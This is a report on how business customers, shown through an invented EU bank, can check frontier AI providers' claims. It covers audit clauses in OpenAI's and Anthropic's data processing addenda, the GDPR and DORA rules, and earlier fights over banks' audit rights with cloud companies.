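# Can business customers audit the companies that make frontier AI models?

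## What a customer needs to know about its provider

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, develop these models and sell access to other businesses, which use them to write software, search documents or answer letters. In this report, a provider is a company that develops frontier models, and a customer is a business that uses a provider's model in its own work or products. A provider makes claims about how it treats data, how well it protects its systems and how it tested the model. The customer takes much of this on trust, and has to decide which claims to believe and whether it can check them.

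### What the customer buys

Access to a frontier model is a remote service. The customer's software sends text to the provider's computers through an application programming interface (API), the model processes the text there, and a reply comes back. The customer never holds the model itself. Its weights, the very large set of numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds, stay on machines under the provider's control, and the training data stays with the provider too. The same goes for a lot of decisions by the provider's staff, such as who may open a customer's prompts or how strict a safety filter should be. (Some developers do publish their weights, and a customer can run its own copy of those models. The problem here concerns the ones that stay behind an API.)

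Customers typically get very general information about training data. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* lists public knowledge on the internet and data from partnerships with third parties among the company's sources. That is probably accurate, but it would not help a customer find out whether a particular archive was included.

The provider can also change the service while the customer is using it. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic commits not to update the weights or configuration behind an existing model identifier, such as claude-sonnet-4-6; a new version gets a new identifier. But the systems around the model can change, including the router that directs requests, the safety classifiers that screen them, and the sampling logic that turns the model's probabilities into words. Anthropic acknowledges that these updates occasionally cause small differences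 in behaviour under the same identifier.

A provider's terms can also change. Some business customers had arranged zero data retention, under which the provider keeps no prompts or replies once it has answered. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention period for its Mythos-class models and for later models it judges similar in capability. Among business customers, this affected only those with zero-retention workspaces. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported the 30-day period in August. At that time OpenAI was offering eligible API customers zero retention even with its most advanced models, as its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains. Anthropic then moved to soften its rule with a programme under which zero-retention customers would store the data themselves or with certain cloud companies.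 Older Anthropic models kept their old terms, but a risk assessment from May 2026 that relied on zero retention was out of date by mid-June for any customer that moved to Anthropic's newest models.

### Buying directly or through a cloud platform

A customer can buy access to a model from its developer or from a cloud company that offers it. Anthropic's models, for example, are available through Anthropic's API, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud.

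A customer that buys directly from the developer has one company to question, while one that buys through a cloud platform has two. The cloud company runs the platform, so it has to answer for much of the security and data handling, and it may already have been through the customer's supplier checks for other services. Only the developer can answer for how it trained and tested the model. A customer could also easily miss differences in when models retire. Anthropic's *Claude on Amazon Bedrock (Opus 4.6 and earlier)* warns that on platforms operated by a partner, the partner sets the retirement dates, which can differ from the developer's own schedule.

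Anthropic's *Choosing a model* said in 2025 that models with the same snapshot date were identical on every platform. That assurance does not obviously cover the routing and filtering around the model, where Anthropic says most unexpected changes in behaviour originate. AWS's *Available models* also describes a service called Claude Platform on AWS, which exists alongside Bedrock and offers the same models as Anthropic's own API under the same identifiers. A customer therefore needs to know which product it has bought, not just which model, before it can work out whom to ask.

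### An invented bank and its five questions

In an invented example, a mid-sized EU bank buys access to a frontier model directly from its developer for €2 million a year and uses it to draft replies to customer complaints. An employee reads, corrects and sends each draft. The complaints contain names and account numbers and often describe a divorce, an illness or a debt, and all of this goes into the prompt. If a draft wrongly tells a customer that they have no claim and the employee misses the error, this causes a legal problem for the bank and a worse one for the customer. As an EU financial firm, the bank must also comply with the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which governs how such firms use technology suppliers.

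Like any customer, the bank wants to know five things: how the provider handles its data, how secure the provider is, which model is answering, how the provider tested that model and how the model behaves, and whether the service will last. The bank and its provider are fictional, but real providers make claims on each point, and outsiders can check some of these claims much more fully than others.

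Under its ordinary terms for API customers, described in *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, Anthropic commits to deleting inputs and outputs automatically within 30 days. There are exceptions for services where the customer controls a longer period, separate agreements, legal obligations, and cases where Anthropic needs the material for longer to enforce its usage policy. The bank can read these exceptions, but it cannot see from outside whether one of them applied to a given complaint letter, or whether the deletion ran at all. It also cannot verify from outside OpenAI's assurance that it does not train its models on business customers' data by default.

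OpenAI says it encrypts stored business data with AES-256, a standard encryption method, and protects data in transit with version 1.2 or later of TLS, the protocol behind secure web connections. The bank's engineers can confirm the TLS version on their own connection in about a minute, but they cannot see the stored data to check how it is encrypted. Even if it is encrypted with AES-256, the bank still needs to know who holds the keys and who can ask for them.

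Anthropic's pinned identifier is its claim about which model the customer is using. Suppose the bank tests the model in March, approves it for handling complaints, and notices in October that the drafts have become shorter and more apologetic. Anthropic's guidance is that an infrastructure update is the most likely cause. That may be right, but the bank sees only the model's output, where a change in the weights could look much the same as a change in a filter.

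Some of a provider's claims about testing and behaviour are weighty, such as whether a model deceives people or would help a criminal, but smaller ones can matter just as much to a bank's complaints department. Anthropic stated that it trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, on public information up to July 2025, but that the model's knowledge was most extensive and reliable only up to January 2025. If a rule on overdraft charges had changed in April 2025, the model might have drafted confident letters under the old rule. The bank could look for this gap by asking the model about events before and after January, but it would mostly have to take the July date on trust.

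A customer also needs to know whether the service will last. Anthropic gives every model identifier its own retirement schedule, so the bank knows that the model it approved will eventually be retired and that it will then have to test and approve a successor. No inspection can confirm that a provider will keep to its schedule. An inspector could at most look at what makes the schedule believable, such as the provider's finances, its computing capacity and whether it kept to earlier dates.

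### Audits, and what passes for them

People in this field use the word "audit" loosely, so a customer may think it has something it does not have.

In an audit, strictly speaking, someone independent gathers evidence about an organisation, compares it with criteria set in advance and reports a conclusion. When the organisation is a supplier, most of the evidence concerns its controls, which are the procedures and technical safeguards it uses to make something happen or prevent it. Examples are a rule that an engineer needs a colleague's approval to open customer prompts and a program that deletes those prompts after 30 days.

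A questionnaire is much weaker than an audit. The bank sends its provider a spreadsheet asking whether it deletes prompts within 30 days, and someone at the provider types "yes". The answer has some value, since a false one could have legal consequences, but the bank still has only the provider's word. An auditor checking the same claim would choose some prompts from known dates, look for them in the live systems and the backups, read the deletion program's logs, and ask the engineer in charge what happens when the program fails.

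In a test, by contrast, the customer tries the service and observes the result. The bank might run 500 old complaints through the model and have experienced staff grade the drafts. It needs only black-box access for this, the ability to send inputs and read outputs with no view of the model's internals or of the company, and it can repeat the exercise whenever it likes. For the quality of the drafts, a test is better evidence than any audit of the provider's paperwork. For deletion it is useless. (Auditors run tests too, so the boundary is not perfectly clean. The difference that matters is whether the examiner can see inside the company.)

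An attestation is a report or certificate in which an independent firm gives its conclusion on a provider's controls. The most common in this market is the SOC 2 report, in which an accountant assesses a service company's controls over security and related matters, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). OpenAI is referring to this kind of examination when it tells business customers that it has "successfully completed a SOC 2 audit". "Audit" is a fair word, since an outside firm did examine the company. But the customer didn't appoint that firm or decide what it examined, and can get only a document.

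Assurance is the confidence that all such evidence justifies. It comes in degrees and applies to a particular claim, so the bank might reasonably have strong assurance about a provider's encryption and almost none about its training data. An audit right is a contract clause or legal rule that lets a customer, or someone acting for it, examine the provider's controls. Having the right gives a customer no assurance until someone uses it.

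### What financial firms know about the AI they buy

The best figures on how customers manage today come from British finance. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the conduct regulator for financial firms, ran their fourth survey on AI in finance in 2026 and published it in October as *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Participation was voluntary, as the law firm Burges Salmon noted. The survey drew responses from 196 firms, including banks, insurers and investment firms, and 105 of them completed the full version, according to *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) on the technology news site DIGIT.

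The figures closest to the bank's problem come from *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026). In that paper, 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of the AI systems they get from third parties, compared with 77% for systems they had developed themselves, and 81% relied on vendor assurance and contractual arrangements. The 24% and 81% add up to more than 100%, so if both have the same base, some firms reported deep knowledge and also relied on the vendor. In some cases, "vendor assurance" may mean only a completed questionnaire. The firms were also judging their own knowledge and, if anything, probably overstated it.

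In the previous survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), firms described their understanding of all the AI they used, whether they had built or bought it. Of those using or planning to use AI, 46% chose "partial understanding" and 34% "complete understanding". The regulators attributed the lack of complete understanding largely to third-party models. The 2026 figures separate bought systems from those built in-house, so they show the gap between the two far more clearly, but because the questions differed, the two surveys don't establish a trend.

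Third-party systems made up 39% of the AI systems that firms reported in 2026, up from 33% in 2024 and 17% in 2022. Among systems that firms rated as highly material, the share was 53%, up from 35% in 2024. Materiality is the firm's own rating of how much a system matters. For the 2024 survey, the regulators defined it by size (such as the number of customers a model affects), importance to business decisions, and possible effect on the firm's solvency and financial performance.

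By a rough calculation from these shares, a bought system was about as likely as one built in-house to be rated highly material in 2024, and nearly 1.8 times as likely by 2026. That would be a striking shift from buying AI for peripheral work to buying it for core work, but the comparison is uncertain. The two samples differ (118 firms answered in 2024), and the regulators caution against comparing them directly. The ten firms with the most systems account for 43% of the total, so a change of practice at a few large banks could alter the result. Highly material systems also fell from 16% of all systems to around 7%, although their number rose, which may mean that firms had added many minor tools or had become stricter about the label.

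Third-party AI can also include systems that are not frontier models. Generative AI, which produces text or images, accounted for 56% of reported systems in 2026, and a bought system might instead be a fraud detector from a small specialist willing to show a bank's engineers how it works. The survey therefore covers a wider problem than the invented bank's. Customers probably know even less when the supplier is a frontier developer, but the published percentages do not separate those cases.

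When the regulators asked what held firms back from using more third-party AI, 40% named information security and operational resilience as a major constraint and 34% named limited transparency into the systems. The most common governance difficulty, picked by 54% of respondents, was applying model risk management to vendors' models. Model risk management is the set of checks that banks run on any model behind their decisions, and it assumes that someone at the bank can look at how the model was built. About 40% of respondents now rate dependence on critical third parties as a high or severe concern, and 63% expect to do so within one to three years.

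## Reading and negotiating the audit clause

Most firms in the 2026 British survey relied on vendor assurance and contracts, and the invented bank also starts with its contract. It may have to search for the audit clause. A frontier provider's main terms cover fees, permitted uses and liability, while the right to audit is in a separate data processing addendum, which governs how the provider handles personal data for its customers.

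Article 28(3)(h) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires the audit clause whenever one company processes personal data on behalf of another. The processing company must give its customer all the information needed to show that it meets its obligations under that article, and must allow for and contribute to audits, including inspections, by the customer or an auditor the customer appoints.

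### How OpenAI's and Anthropic's clauses differ

OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers audits in section 2.8. The current version of Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025), in force since February 2025, covers them in sections F.1 to F.4.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Documents on request | Policies and other information needed to show compliance, once a year | Audit reports or certificates, such as a SOC 2 report |
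| Condition for an audit | Only as far as data protection law requires | Both sides agree the start date, scope, duration and security arrangements |
| Frequency | Once a year | Once in 12 months, or more often after signs of non-compliance or if a data protection regulator requires it |
| Cost | Customer pays | Customer pays, including Anthropic's reasonable costs unless data protection law requires the audit or it follows a security breach |
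| Substitute for an audit | A summary of audit reports, where the law permits | None |
| Use of the findings | They are OpenAI's confidential information | Only for the customer's regulatory audit duties or to confirm compliance with the addendum |

OpenAI's condition about data protection law hardly restricts an EU bank, because GDPR requires audits. A customer in a country without such a law may have no audit right under section 2.8.

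OpenAI's option to offer a summary instead of an inspection matters more. It applies only where the law permits, and whether the law does is arguable. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, issued guidelines on the point in 2021. According to datenrecht.ch, a site on data law, the guidelines let the customer choose the auditor and the type of audit, and the parties may negotiate the cost as long as it isn't prohibitive. On that reading, the bank could reject the summary and insist on an inspection. OpenAI's lawyers could answer that the bank is entitled only to what is necessary, and that a recent independent report is enough.

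Anthropic's clause doesn't depend on the customer's local law, but the need to agree on scope could slow an audit down. Anthropic can't refuse an audit outright, but it can disagree about what the auditors should see, and the addendum sets no deadline for settling that. If the talks fail, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* provide for 45 days of informal discussion and then, for an EU customer, a single arbitrator in Dublin. Under the exception to the yearly limit, the bank's privacy regulator could trigger a second audit within the year, but its banking supervisor could not.

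EU customers may have another audit right. The law firm Heuking (2026) points out that Anthropic's addendum automatically incorporates the EU's standard contractual clauses, which are fixed terms for sending personal data abroad. These clauses allow audits, including inspections of premises, with no fixed yearly limit, and they override the rest of the addendum where the two conflict. But they apply only as far as the law requires, and an EU customer signs with Anthropic's Irish company, so the bank's lawyers would first have to work out whether the clauses give the bank itself any rights against the American parent.

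### What an auditor could look at

Under either addendum, the bank's auditors could trace a complaint letter through the provider's systems and check who opened it, which subcontractors received it and whether the deletion program removed it. These checks would answer most of the bank's questions about its data.

Anthropic's audit clause goes further on security than OpenAI's. It covers "applicable controls", and a schedule to the addendum lists many of them, including multi-factor authentication for every system that processes customer data, logs of what employees do in those systems, and yearly penetration tests in which outside specialists try to break in. An auditor could check each item on that list. A customer can also get a summary of the latest penetration test just by asking. OpenAI's clause allows an audit only if it is necessary to confirm that the company processes personal data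 as its addendum requires, which leaves more room to argue that a given control is out of scope.

Neither company's addendum or main terms let a customer examine how the provider trained or tested a model, or what it has changed since. The closest provision is a line in Anthropic's schedule about procedures to test, approve and monitor all changes to technology that processes customer data. A server running the model processes customer data, so the bank could argue that its auditors may see the change records behind the shorter, more apologetic drafts it noticed in October. Anthropic could reply that the schedule is about data security. Even if the bank won, it would learn when someone approved a change but little about how the change affected its letters. Both companies forbid reverse engineering, so the bank may not take the service apart to find out.

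The same schedule includes a yearly test of Anthropic's business continuity plan, which offers some reassurance about outages. It doesn't protect customers from losing the service for commercial reasons, since Anthropic may end the contract for convenience on 30 days' notice.

The bank should also check how each provider's text describes the bank's data. Anthropic's addendum lists "None" under "special categories" of personal data, a GDPR term that includes health information. OpenAI states that no sensitive data is intended unless a user includes it unexpectedly. The bank knows that the complaints it handles regularly mention illness, so if it signed either text unchanged, an auditor's first finding might be that the bank had misdescribed its own data.

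### What the customer can do about a bad finding

If the bank had signed Anthropic's standard terms and its auditors found complaint letters in a backup long after the deletion date, it could give notice of a material breach. Anthropic would then have 30 days to fix the problem before the bank could terminate on that ground, although customers may leave at any time anyway. Any compensation would be capped at the fees the bank had paid in the previous 12 months, here about €2 million, and would exclude lost profits, lost goodwill and the cost of buying a substitute service. A serious leak of complaint letters could cost the bank much more than that.

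The bank's position is weaker still when it comes to the model's behaviour. Anthropic provides the service "as is", disclaims any warranty that outputs are accurate, and makes the customer responsible for evaluating them. If a draft wrongly denies a claim and the bank sends it, the bank bears the loss. (Anthropic does defend customers, outside the cap, against claims that its training data or the model's outputs infringe intellectual property.) So even if the bank saw all of Anthropic's test results, it would have little claim over a badly tested model, because Anthropic has not promised it any particular result.

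The May 2025 version of OpenAI's *Services Agreement* is a little more generous. OpenAI warrants that its services will conform in all material respects to its documentation, which includes what it publishes. A bank that could show a mismatch could at least point to a broken promise. If an update materially reduces what the service can do, OpenAI notifies the customer, who then has five business days to decide whether to leave on 30 days' notice. If OpenAI materially weakens its security measures, the five business days run from the update, so a customer that first notices in the second week has missed the deadline.

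Leaving may also be expensive. Unless the customer terminates for cause, any unpaid minimum commitment becomes due immediately, and it isn't clear that leaving over a reduced service counts as "for cause". OpenAI's liability is capped at 12 months' payments, with exceptions such as gross negligence. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, captured a later version dated January 2026 with the same exit right and cap, and had recorded no change to either by October.

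### The stricter rules for financial firms

The bank can also rely on DORA, whose Article 30 lists what a financial firm's contracts with technology suppliers must contain. The requirements for all such contracts, reproduced in Advisera's *Article 30*, are fairly modest. For example, the full contract must be in one written document and describe the services completely, including whether the supplier may subcontract important parts of them.

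Many more requirements apply if the service supports a "critical or important function". The Art of Service, a compliance publisher, lists measurable service levels, tests of the supplier's contingency plans, an exit strategy with a mandatory transition period, and the supplier's participation in threat-led penetration tests, which are simulated attacks on live systems. The bank, its appointed auditor and its supervisor must also have "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit", in the wording reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, and no other contract term may impede or limit their effective exercise. A clause that limits audits to once a year, or requires the provider to agree to their scope, does not fit that wording. The one exception is that the parties may agree on another form of assurance where an audit would affect other clients' rights. A provider whose machines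 handle many customers' prompts side by side will probably want to use it.

Suppliers have disliked the word "unrestricted". In November 2024, someone asked the EU's supervisors how it could be reconciled with a Finnish law that stops telecom operators from giving out certain data. The EU's insurance and pensions authority, EIOPA, rejected the question because its Q&A tool is not for questions that cast doubt on the law itself (*DORA 134*), so the wording is unchanged.

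This right isn't limited to personal data, so the bank could reasonably ask to see how the provider controls changes to the model. It is less clear whether the bank could also see tests of the model's honesty, because DORA is a law about operational resilience.

The bank's audit rights therefore depend largely on whether answering complaints is a critical or important function. Roughly, a function qualifies if its disruption would materially impair the bank's finances or the continuity of its services, or if its failure would materially impair the bank's compliance with financial law. Employees could write the letters themselves if the model went down, which suggests that answering complaints doesn't qualify. But handling complaints properly is a regulatory duty, and several months of subtly wrong drafts could put the bank in breach of it. I expect most banks to choose the lower classification,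 partly because a provider will sign that contract sooner. That choice gives up the bank's statutory claim to an unrestricted audit.

Either way, Article 28 makes the bank fully responsible for its own compliance (official text on EUR-Lex). If the bank uses its audit rights, it must decide in advance how often to audit and which areas to cover. For technically complex services, it must also verify that its auditors have the necessary skills, and people who can audit a frontier developer are not easy to find.

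Supervisors have started to apply this framework to frontier AI. *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026), a July statement from the European Supervisory Authorities, the EU's three financial authorities, mainly urges firms to strengthen their defences against AI-assisted attacks, and its annex adds no requirements. *Frontier AI and DORA* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, notes that the statement places no new legal obligations on AI providers. But Goodwin expects banks to ask providers more detailed questions, including how they govern model development and how a model can fail. Goodwin acts for service providers and advises them to hold banks to what is proportionate, so a bank can expect the provider's lawyers to know how little DORA requires for a non-critical service.

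### Who offers a DORA contract

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to publish a DORA addendum, though either may sign one privately. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* offers a SOC 2 report and ISO certificates. Compound's *Anthropic Data Processing Addendum GDPR Article 28 compliance review guide* describes Anthropic's data processing addendum as a standard agreement with no provisions specific to financial services. OpenAI added a section on its financial-services products to its service terms in September 2026, but ConductAtlas describes it as disclaimers and limitations.

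Some smaller AI companies do offer one. DeepL, a translation company, says on its *DORA Addendum* page that it generally assumes its services support non-critical functions, and that it can't give customers direct audit rights over its subcontractors.

Microsoft's *DORA-Finanzdienstleistungen-Addendum* (2024), a German-language supplement to the company's existing financial-services amendment, goes much further. During an audit, the bank or its supervisor may make on-site copies of documents that are critical to Microsoft's operations. If an audit would interfere with other customers' rights, Microsoft will make commercially reasonable efforts to agree on an alternative that gives similar assurance. Microsoft will also take part in threat-led penetration tests where DORA requires them, and customers may terminate if its management of technology risk has demonstrable weaknesses. The addendum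 expires after 36 months at the latest, so a bank needs to keep track of the expiry date.

### When someone else sells the model

A bank that buys through a cloud platform may get better audit terms, because cloud companies made concessions to financial customers years ago, but those terms let it examine the cloud company's controls, not the developer's. Anthropic's *How do I view and sign your Data Processing Addendum (DPA)?* states that when a customer reaches Claude through a third-party platform, that platform's terms govern. Sections F.1 to F.4 then no longer apply, and Anthropic has no obligation to let the bank audit it.

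Microsoft's addendum could close part of this gap. It gives customers the right to audit "important providers", meaning material subcontractors that support critical or important online services, and Microsoft supplies a current list on request. According to Jose Lugo's *Claude, Anthropic, and the Microsoft Contract*, a post on a personal website, Anthropic is a subprocessor for Microsoft's Copilot, so it might appear on that list. A developer whose model runs entirely on the cloud company's own machines might not be a subcontractor. The bank should ask for the list to check whether the developer is on it.

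Software vendors that build on a frontier model stand between the customer and the model's developer. In a draft addendum, BRYTER (2026), whose software offers Claude models, accepts liability to its customers if Anthropic fails to meet its data protection obligations. This lets customers claim against BRYTER but not inspect Anthropic. The draft also commits BRYTER to warn customers if Anthropic's certification under the EU–US Data Privacy Framework ends, but Heuking, writing at about the same time, found no such certification in Anthropic's public information. Buyers should check discrepancies like this before signing.

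### What the bank should ask for

The bank should ask its provider for a signed addendum with these terms:

- The audit right covers the service as a whole, including records of changes to the model, router and filters behind the bank's pinned identifier.
- The bank may audit again within the year after an incident, or whenever its financial supervisor asks.
- If the two sides haven't agreed on scope within 30 days, an independent auditor decides it.
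- The bank may show the findings to its supervisor, and to other customers of the provider who accept the same confidentiality terms.
- The provider has a fixed time to repair what an audit finds. If it misses the deadline, the bank may leave without paying the rest of any minimum commitment.
- The liability cap is higher for data breaches, and the provider keeps the service running for at least six months after either side ends the contract.
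- The description of the data mentions health information.

Where these terms appear in the contract also matters. In OpenAI's agreement, the order form takes precedence over the rest of the agreement, and later updates to the standard terms generally don't affect an order form both sides have signed. Anthropic can change its commercial terms 30 days after posting an update, so a negotiated clause needs wording that protects it from such changes.

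The bank will probably get the reports, answers to its questionnaire, a corrected description of its data and a call with the security team. It has a fair chance of a DORA addendum for a non-critical service and of permission to show findings to its supervisor. It might get a contractual right to an on-site audit, with the scope to be agreed later. It is unlikely to get records of model changes, and advance notice of changes is a more realistic request. It is least likely to get test results beyond those the provider already publishes.

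A customer's size matters a lot in these negotiations. Sentry, which sells error-tracking software, lets any regulated financial customer sign its basic DORA addendum but offers the additional provisions for critical services only to customers on its enterprise plan. Large customers can also influence a frontier provider. Enterprise DNA (2026) reported that Anthropic's programme for customer-held data responded to objections from enterprise customers, and named Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Citi and Visa in connection with it. A mid-sized bank spending €2 million a year can't expect the same attention.

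But the law gives the bank an argument that a bigger customer in another industry wouldn't have. If the function is critical, the bank cannot legally sign without the audit right, and every other EU bank has to ask for the same right. A provider that refuses therefore gives up critical-function work for all of them. The argument disappears if the bank classifies the function as non-critical, and it is weak if the provider knows the bank will sign regardless. Before talks begin, the bank should settle the classification and run its 500 old complaints through a second provider's model. It should also keep its employees able to write the letters without any model, so that it can walk away from the deal.

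## Asking for an on-site audit: what happened with cloud providers

Even if the bank wins a contractual right to an on-site audit, it still has to get its auditors into the building. Banks spent much of the 2010s trying to do that with cloud companies, which rent out computing power and storage on machines that many customers share. Broadly, the cloud companies refused, regulators insisted, and the companies gave way, but the first concessions went to supervisors and did little for the banks' own auditors. The rules that later promised banks full access also let them leave it unused most of the time.

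### Why cloud companies said no

By December 2006, European banking supervisors had included audit rights in their outsourcing guidelines. Outsourcing suppliers then typically ran a tailored service for each client, and a supplier with twelve clients can let each of them visit its site. That is harder for a cloud company, which sells one standard service to a very large number of customers. Cloud companies also had no part in the rules their bank customers were under.

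Much of the evidence about the refusals dates from 2017, when the European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU's banking regulator, consulted on draft recommendations for banks that use cloud services. NVB, the Dutch banks' association, said in its *Response to consultation on recommendations on outsourcing to cloud service providers* that major cloud companies generally would not allow on-site inspections by customers or on their behalf, so banks could rely only on third-party assurance. It doubted that any cloud company would ever grant "unrestricted rights of inspection".

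Another respondent to the consultation called on-site audits a "red-line" for most cloud companies. The respondent said the companies objected because visitors might see other customers' data, an audit would disrupt processes that they run identically for everyone, and data sits in so many facilities that visiting one shows little. A third respondent said the companies preferred a single outside audit whose results they could give to every client. A fourth thought that a high-value customer might negotiate access to the premises but that a small one had almost no chance.

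CISPE, an association of European cloud infrastructure providers, argued in its response to the consultation that independent experts already inspected its members' premises and that physical visits could put customers' data at risk. It preferred "logical access", in which an auditor examines systems and records on a screen, without physical access to the machines. It wanted the EBA to have banks consult certificates first and do their own audits only afterwards.

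### The Dutch central bank's agreements

By then some supervisors had been able to examine cloud companies for years. In December 2011 the Dutch central bank (DNB), which also supervises financial firms, issued a circular on cloud outsourcing. It required firms, among other things, to get their cloud suppliers to agree that DNB could examine the suppliers' facilities. Mondaq's *Dutch financial regulator agrees with Microsoft on audit right for cloud contracts* describes firms that needed this agreement but whose suppliers wouldn't sign it.

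DNB had no authority over the suppliers, so it approached Microsoft and others directly, partly on behalf of an informal group of supervisors from countries including the United States, Japan and the United Kingdom. On 6 November 2012, DNB announced that Microsoft had accepted the audit right for Dutch financial firms using Office 365.

Microsoft faced commercial pressure to agree, because Dutch financial firms could not use a cloud company that DNB had no right to examine. It used its concession to attract customers. Its regional legal director, Dervish Tayyip, said that the cloud could fit the rules if customers chose their vendor carefully. Computable, a Dutch technology publication, reported that Rackspace, a hosting company, then offered every customer under DNB's supervision a new contract that included DNB's right to examine. Amazon announced in 2013 that its cloud met DNB's requirement.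 Google was the last of the four to announce an agreement, which Regulation Tomorrow's *DNB reaches agreement with Google on right to examine* (2016) dates to 30 June 2016.

The terms the companies agreed to are harder to establish. Mondaq describes an audit right in all Office 365 contracts with Dutch financial firms. But when the legal news service Out-Law asked DNB for a copy of the agreement, DNB declined, and a spokesman said there was no template clause. Out-Law's *Cloud computing, Microsoft, the Dutch regulator and financial services* reports that he did confirm DNB could "visit Microsoft at any moment" to check financial firms' data under specific contracts.

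Amazon's "approval" was even vaguer. DNB had cleared one obstacle for Amazon's customers, which is less than approving Amazon itself. Out-Law's *Amazon cloud platform meets supervision requirements, says Dutch financial services regulator* reported that the published wording came from Amazon and that neither side answered questions about how DNB would examine data on Amazon's machines. A DNB spokesman told CIO, a technology magazine, that firms still had to inform DNB before they moved anything to the cloud and let it review their risk analysis.

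None of these reports describes a way for a bank's own auditors to inspect a cloud provider. Under the Microsoft agreement, Dutch banks could lawfully use Office 365, and DNB could inspect Microsoft on the public's behalf. But John Salmon, the financial services lawyer who wrote Out-Law's analysis, doubted that regulators had the resources to inspect cloud facilities abroad, or that such visits would tell them much about the quality of the processing. Supervisors have made some visits, including one by the US Federal Reserve to an Amazon data centre. NVB's complaint that cloud companies turned customers away came almost five years after the Microsoft agreement, and NVB acknowledged in the same response that some supervisors already had examination rights.

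### The European Banking Authority's rules

The EBA finished its work in December 2017, and its recommendations applied from July 2018. According to the EBA's *Recommendations on outsourcing to cloud service providers* (2017), a bank should have a written agreement that gives the bank, anyone it appoints and its statutory auditor two things:

- full access to the cloud company's business premises, including the devices, systems, networks and data it uses to provide the service
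- unrestricted rights to inspect and audit the service

The bank's supervisor was to have the same rights. Whoever planned a visit had to give reasonable notice, except in an emergency.

Several of the 47 respondents had asked the EBA to soften this. Some wanted data centres excluded from "business premises", but the EBA said that they counted. Others pointed out that cloud contracts commonly limited how many audits a customer could carry out each year, and the EBA agreed that there should be no such limit. It left the question of charges to the contract. By that reading, the once-a-year limit in OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard addenda would have been unacceptable in a bank's cloud contract, but their clauses making the customer pay would have been acceptable.

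The EBA was much more relaxed about how banks used these rights. A bank could exercise them "in a risk-based manner", and could use its own auditors, join a pooled audit with other customers, or rely on certificates and audit reports supplied by the cloud company. To rely on reports, it had to check that they covered the systems and controls it considered key, and that later editions still did. It had to be satisfied that the auditor was competent and had tested whether the controls worked in practice. It also needed a contractual right to ask for a wider scope. NVB had wanted reliance on reports to be the main rule, and CISPE had wanted reports to come first, but the EBA declined to rank the options.

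So a bank could comply without sending anyone on site, as long as it had the right to do so. The EBA insisted on this right because a bank stays responsible for whatever it outsources. Even an unused right has some value, since the bank can follow up on gaps in a report, and a provider that knows this may answer more carefully.

In 2019 the EBA folded the cloud recommendations into general outsourcing guidelines. CISPE (2018), a trade association of cloud providers, had complained that the draft would "singularly fail to take the nature of cloud into account" and could lead to inappropriate audits. The guidelines added a warning that, for critical or important functions, banks should not rely solely on certificates and providers' reports over time. In *Guidelines on outsourcing*, a slide presentation of the new rules, Rummel (2019) explained that the bank must eventually carry out its own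 audit or appoint its own external auditor. But "over time" sets no deadline, so a bank could plausibly spend its first year or two with a provider relying only on certificates and reports.

These guidelines no longer apply to the invented bank's case. The EBA replaced them in September 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *EBA Publishes Updated Guidelines on Third-Party Risk Management* (2026) explains that the new ones exclude information and communication technology services, which DORA covers. DORA closely follows the EBA's 2017 text in its unrestricted right of access for critical functions and its exception where an audit would affect other clients.

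### What the cloud companies put in their contracts

The financial-services amendment in Microsoft (2017) dates from October 2017, two months before the EBA's final recommendations, so it doesn't quite fit the account in which regulators forced cloud providers to accept audits in 2017 and 2019. It already had one section on a regulator's right to examine Microsoft and another on the customer's own examination, monitoring and audit rights. For regulators' examinations, each side paid its own costs.

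The EBA had published its draft in May 2017, so Microsoft may have been preparing for the final version. It may equally have been responding to national rules, which commonly required contracts to give the bank full audit rights, according to a 2015 EBA survey. Meanwhile, NVB's members were reporting flat refusals from major cloud companies. Both accounts can be true if banks with a contractual right to audit still had trouble arranging a visit, or if Microsoft was ahead of its competitors.

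Later terms follow the regulators' language closely. One version of Microsoft's financial services terms promises regulators an "unrestricted right to examine or audit" its online services, with full access to all relevant business premises, and its DORA-era terms repeat the promise. Customers elsewhere still had to negotiate for audit rights. SIFMA (2024), a white paper on cloud contracts from the American securities industry's trade association, has adjacent sections on financial firms' audit rights and cloud companies' audits of themselves.

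### How good the objections were

Made-up figures can test the objection about numbers. Suppose a provider has 5,000 business customers, and each carries out one audit a year that takes up five days of the provider's staff time. That comes to 25,000 staff days, or about 114 people working full time for 220 days a year. If each audit team spends two days on site, about 45 teams of strangers will be in the provider's buildings on an average working day, which no company that takes security seriously would want.

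The result depends heavily on the assumption that every customer audits. If one customer in twenty audits in a given year, the provider needs 1,250 staff days, which is fewer than six people. At €1,500 a day, five days of staff time cost €7,500. That is less than 0.4% of what the invented bank pays each year, but more than the whole bill of a customer that spends €5,000. The objection is therefore a good reason not to promise every small customer a visit, but it doesn't justify refusing one to a regulated bank with a critical function.

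Only a few people may be able to answer the auditors' questions, and this limit is harder to overcome. If only three engineers understand the deletion program, all 250 audits will need those three, and hiring more staff to host visitors won't help. The EBA left the parties to agree on charges in their contract, so a provider could bill for the engineers' hours, but the engineers would still lose the time.

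Cloud companies already let certification auditors in, which weakens the confidentiality objection. CISPE relied on those inspections in its own argument. A visit can therefore be compatible with other customers' privacy, at least when the provider knows the auditors and has agreed the method. Some techniques do carry a risk, such as scanning a live system shared by hundreds of customers, which could slow it down or expose somebody's files. For those cases, the EBA told the customer and provider to agree on another method that gives similar assurance.

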